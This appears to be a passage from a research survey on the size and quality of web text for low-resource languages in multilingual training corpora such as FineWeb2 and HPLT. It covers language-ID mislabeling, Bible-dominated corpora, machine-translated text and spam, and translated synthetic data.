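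Languages with little text gain more from text in other languages. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch in one language with continuing to train a multilingual model in that language. Starting from the multilingual model was better when training on fewer than 144 billion tokens, and training from scratch was better above 283 billion. The crossover point varied by language between those two figures. In HPLT 3.0, Czech (126 billion tokens) and Basque (3.2 billion) fall below that range, while French and Spanish are far above it. The thresholds apply to models with 2 billion parameters and would probably be higher for larger ones.

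These experiments also can't show how much foreign text adds to a model's useful knowledge. A Czech court ruling may contain facts that no English page mentions. Learning them could make a model more useful to an English speaker while barely changing its average loss on English text.

### What developers actually use

Developers have used much less non-English text than the web offers. According to Longpre and colleagues, only 8% of the training tokens for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, were non-English. That is about 1.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, a quarter of what FineWeb2 holds. The developers of Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in 2025, report about 40% non-English data in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Both percentages include computer code in the total, so the non-English share of ordinary writing is somewhat higher.

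More recent mixes are mostly secret. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but it has not disclosed even the total for the newer Qwen3.8. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) tries to estimate what such models were trained on, but it has to work from six assumed mixes of English, Chinese, other languages, code, mathematics and dialogue.

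## How small are the stocks of low-resource languages, and how much is usable?

Most languages in the large corpora have very little text. Of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, 1,226 have more than 100 documents, 474 have more than 1,000, and 203 have at least 10,000. Some have fewer than 20 documents, and most of the world's about 7,000 languages are missing.

HPLT 2.0 covers fewer languages, but *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) gives word counts for all 193 language varieties in the dataset. The table shows five of the smaller ones.

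| Language | Main country | Words (millions) | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | New Zealand | 87 | 108,300 |
| Chichewa | Malawi | 27 | 53,120 |
| Northern Sotho | South Africa | 5.3 | 6,066 |
| Mossi | Burkina Faso | 0.81 | 931 |
| Nuer | South Sudan | 0.39 | 272 |

The smallest entry of all is Acehnese in Arabic script, with 8,363 words in 16 documents.

Even if a tokenizer split every Nuer word into four tokens, the whole Nuer corpus would come to about 1.6 million tokens. Llama 3's training data, at 15 trillion tokens, was more than nine million times as large. Māori has over 200 times as much text as Nuer, but it would still make up only about 0.002% of a training set that size, and repeating the text doesn't close a gap that large.

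These counts are also too high, partly because HPLT 2.0 includes pages repeated across crawls. More seriously, much of the text in a small corpus can be in the wrong language.

### Wrong labels

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still fill a rare language's corpus with text in common ones. Suppose a crawl has one billion documents, of which 10,000 are in a rare language. The classifier finds 95% of these, or 9,500. It also mislabels 0.1% of the other documents, about one million, as being in that language. Less than 1% of the resulting corpus is in the rare language.

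Penedo and colleagues use a general formula for this:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x r}{x r + (1-x) f}$$

Precision is the share of documents labeled as a language that are in that language. Here $x$ is the language's true share of the crawl, $r$ is the fraction of its documents that the classifier finds, and $f$ is the fraction of other documents that wrongly get the label. Common Crawl measured an average $f$ of 0.006% across 1,351 languages for GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2. At that rate, the example has about 60,000 wrongly labeled documents, and precision is still only 14%. For a language with 10 million documents in the same crawl, precision would be 99.4%.

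Real errors are less evenly spread than this. When Penedo and colleagues looked at which languages had the most data, they found 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. This was more text than the finished corpus has in German, and most of the supposed Dagbani was English and German. The rule requiring common words missed this because its list of common Dagbani words included English ones. The team had compiled the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often copy English articles to translate later. With a clean list, the rule removed over 99% of the text.

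To find similar cases, the team made a second kind of word list for each language, containing only words with more than 85% of their occurrences in that language. They counted a document with none of these words as contamination. Most of the 1,900 languages tested had very little contamination, but in about a third it exceeded 10% of documents.

For that third, the team removed documents that contained none of the listed words, unless the web address suggested the right language. Native speakers then checked 2,000 random documents in each of three languages.

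| Language | In the right language before | In the right language after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The remedy worked well for Bavarian, but most of the text labeled as the other two languages was still mislabeled. FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic in 2.4 million documents. If the 4.1% holds for the finished corpus, only about 98,000 of those documents, with perhaps 35 million words, are really in Moroccan Arabic.

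A corpus can also have a low contamination score without being clean. A document needs only one listed word to pass, and the word lists come from the same collection of text that trained the classifier, so documents that resemble that text will tend to pass both the classifier and the word-list test.

### How well do classifiers do on real web pages?

Common Crawl built the CommonLID benchmark to test how well classifiers identify the language of web text. Volunteers, most of whom spoke the languages they labelled, labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. Common Crawl then ran eight classifiers on these lines and scored each by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of text assigned to a language that is actually in that language) with recall (the share of a language's text that the classifier finds).

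GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on CommonLID, counting only the languages it covers. The tests cover different languages, so the type of text may not explain the whole drop. CLD2, which Common Crawl uses to calculate its language shares, scored higher on CommonLID at 79.3, though it covers only 68 of the test's 109 languages, compared with GlotLID's 96. Most of the other programs scored in the 60s or lower.

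GlotLID's score of 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages is weak evidence of its accuracy on the smallest languages, because the Bible was also its main training material for many of them. Common Crawl concludes that nobody can currently measure accuracy for these languages meaningfully, because there is no separate text to test on.

Large language models are not yet an obvious replacement for dedicated language identifiers such as GlotLID. On a mixed sample of 1,351 languages, GlotLID scored 90.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 70.3. A newer model might do better, but running one over billions of documents would be very expensive.

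Checks by people who read the documents give a more direct measure, but they rarely cover the smallest languages. Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 corpora by hand for *Quality at a Glance* (2022) and found that the automatic labels in many large datasets were inaccurate. In the more recent check of HPLT 3.0, which found problems with Bosnian too, Oepen and colleagues estimate that 19% to 31% of the Asturian documents are also in another language, often Spanish. For Yoruba the estimate is only 4% to 11%, which suggests that a fairly small corpus can be mostly correct. But Yoruba has 43 million words in HPLT 2.0, and no comparable check covers languages with as little text as Mossi or Nuer.

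### Bibles and encyclopedias

Text in the right language can still be of limited use if it all covers the same subject. In about 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs (1,320), more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites.

HPLT 2.0 has the same problem. Religious sites supply 99% of its documents in Dyula, 96% in Fon and 95% in Bemba, while Wikipedia supplies 90% in Santali and 80% in Ligurian. The English Bible has a little under 800,000 words, so the entire Mossi corpus is about one Bible long. (The category is somewhat wider than scripture. It includes the site of the Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, which also publishes magazines.)

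A Bible translation shows much of a language's grammar and a reasonable range of its vocabulary, but it has nothing about mobile phones, vaccines or school fees. It also adds almost no new content to a multilingual corpus, because the same book exists in a thousand other languages. A model that learns Fon from this material might form correct sentences but be unable to discuss most things its users would ask about.

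Some small languages are better off. News and media sites supply 61% of the documents in Crimean Tatar and 48% in Tigrinya. A few outlets can make a large difference to a language this small. Burchell and colleagues identify the regional sites of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, both funded by the US government, as major sources for several languages.

### Machine translation and spam

A third problem is text that is in the right language but was machine-translated into it. In the best-known paper raising this concern, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues found that sentences available in many languages tended to be poor translations, which suggests that machines produced them. They concluded that such text makes up a large share of the web in lower-resource languages.

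Corpus builders catch only some machine-translated text. Burchell and colleagues removed pages whose code showed signs of a translation tool, but a site can publish machine translations without such signs. The people who checked HPLT 3.0 counted very obvious machine translation as "unnatural" text, along with keyword lists and leftover menus. Of the two people who checked Czech, one marked 34% of documents as unnatural and the other marked 1%.

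*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 by Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), also shows this difficulty. Slovak is a mid-sized language, with about five million speakers and 26.5 million documents in the version they used. They gave a language model tools for searching the corpus and let it read up to 300 documents in each of three runs. The model proposed rules that picked out suspicious groups of documents, and a native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

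One rule picked out a group of sites on "slo." addresses that looked machine-translated. These sites held 0.28% of all documents. The native speaker found a defect in only one of 14 documents from them, about the same rate as in a random sample (two of 25). The speaker judged whether the text was good Slovak and useful, not whether it was machine-translated, so the sites may be genuine or the translation may be good enough to pass. As translation systems improve, readers will tend to miss more machine-translated text, though better translations also do less harm to a model.

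The audit found much clearer evidence of spam. A single network of machine-generated pages, spread over 2,851 web hosts, accounts for 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, or about 1.4 billion words, which is more than FineWeb2 has in Gujarati. The native speaker marked 14 of 19 sampled documents as defective. The network was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. Most of its pages would have passed even stricter filters, because they are long and the classifier labels them Slovak with high confidence.

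Czech pages mislabeled as Slovak, which might be the most expected error, were a far smaller problem. The rule for finding them flagged 0.12% of documents, and about half of the flagged documents sampled were defective. Šuppa and colleagues measured how often their rules are right but not how much bad text they miss, so the total amount of bad text could be higher. Still, most Slovak documents seem usable.

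Each run of the model cost less than $3, and the finished rules scan the whole corpus in under a second, so similar audits should be affordable for many languages, as long as someone who reads the language can check the results.

### Text that the corpora miss

These errors all make a small language's stock look larger than it is, but other errors make it look smaller. If a classifier has no label for a language, the corpus builders either lose documents in that language or file them under another. Even GlotLID lacks labels for thousands of languages, so these have no corpus, though people may write in them online.

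A classifier can also miss text in languages it has a label for. If its only training text in a language was the Bible, it may not recognise that language in a football report or a comment thread. Common Crawl notes that GlotLID tends to select religious text from mixed web data for this reason. The large share of Bible pages in FineWeb2 is therefore partly due to the classifier, and some of the more varied text that the dataset lacks could already be in the crawls.

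CommonLID can't show how much text is lost this way, because the team used existing classifiers to choose the pages that volunteers labeled. Without that selection, a speaker of a rare language would have had to read an enormous number of pages to find one in that language. Some volunteers had almost nothing to label.

Filters remove still more text, and crawlers miss some. HPLT 2.0 discards any document under 500 characters, which excludes most short posts and messages. It also includes data from the Internet Archive, which supplied more text than Common Crawl in Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages. A corpus made from Common Crawl alone would therefore leave out a lot of text that another crawler has saved. This doesn't prove that Common Crawl covers those languages badly, because Burchell and colleagues processed over four times as much raw data from the Internet Archive as from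 Common Crawl.

Private messages never enter a public crawl, and speech enters only if someone transcribes it. For a language that people mostly speak, or write mainly in chats, the missing material could easily be larger than the correct part of its web corpus. Moroccan Arabic is probably one example. But a developer can't train on private conversations without permission, and transcribing speech requires either paid transcribers or a speech recognition system that already works in the language. This material might become training text one day, but it isn't available now.

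### Can translation enlarge the stock?

A quicker way to get more text is to translate it from English. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million high-quality English web documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. The translations total about 4.8 trillion tokens, an average of 133 billion per language. They contain 182 times as many Maltese tokens as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as many Irish tokens. For German and Spanish, which already have plenty of text, HPLT 3.0 is five to six times as large as the translated set.

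To test whether the translated text is useful, the team trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of either translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0. On standard benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the final scores of the models trained on native text after about 28 billion tokens, and finished training with an average score about 15% higher.

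Idahl and colleagues translated the best-rated pages of an English corpus, while the native text had gone through much looser filtering. They acknowledge that the quality of the English source could explain the whole gain, so the result doesn't show that translated text is better than native text of the same quality. Many of the benchmarks are also translations from English, which probably favours a model trained on translations.

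On Norwegian tests written by Norwegians, however, models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. When people compared pairs of outputs for fluency, they preferred the models trained on native text in five of six languages, but some languages had few judgments (only 20 for Spanish). Translation seems to convey general knowledge well but local knowledge badly, as one would expect when the original pages are about the English-speaking world.

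The 4.8 trillion tokens are also a poor measure of new content, because the same documents appear in all 36 languages. They help a great deal if a developer wants a good Maltese model, but very little if the developer has run out of text for a large multilingual model, since the facts in the translations are already in the 100 billion English tokens. Adding the 4.8 trillion to the world's total supply of text would count the same content up to 36 times.

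The corpus also does not help the smallest languages. It covers only European languages, counting Turkish and Georgian, and all of them have far more text than the languages at the start of this section. Maltese already had 196 million words in HPLT 2.0, over 200 times as many as Mossi. The benefit is uncertain even for Maltese and Irish. Idahl and colleagues used small models that translate one sentence at a time for these two languages, and had people rate translations only in seven others. They did not test the effect of training on translations in the languages with the least text.

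Extending the method to languages like Nuer would require a system that can translate English pages into them well. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Meta that translates from about 1,600 languages with at least some success, and into about 1,200. They found that existing models can often understand a small language but fail to write it, and that their own system can write many more of these languages. Their widest test, from English into 1,560 languages, used the Bible, so a good result is only weak evidence that the system could translate an ordinary web page.
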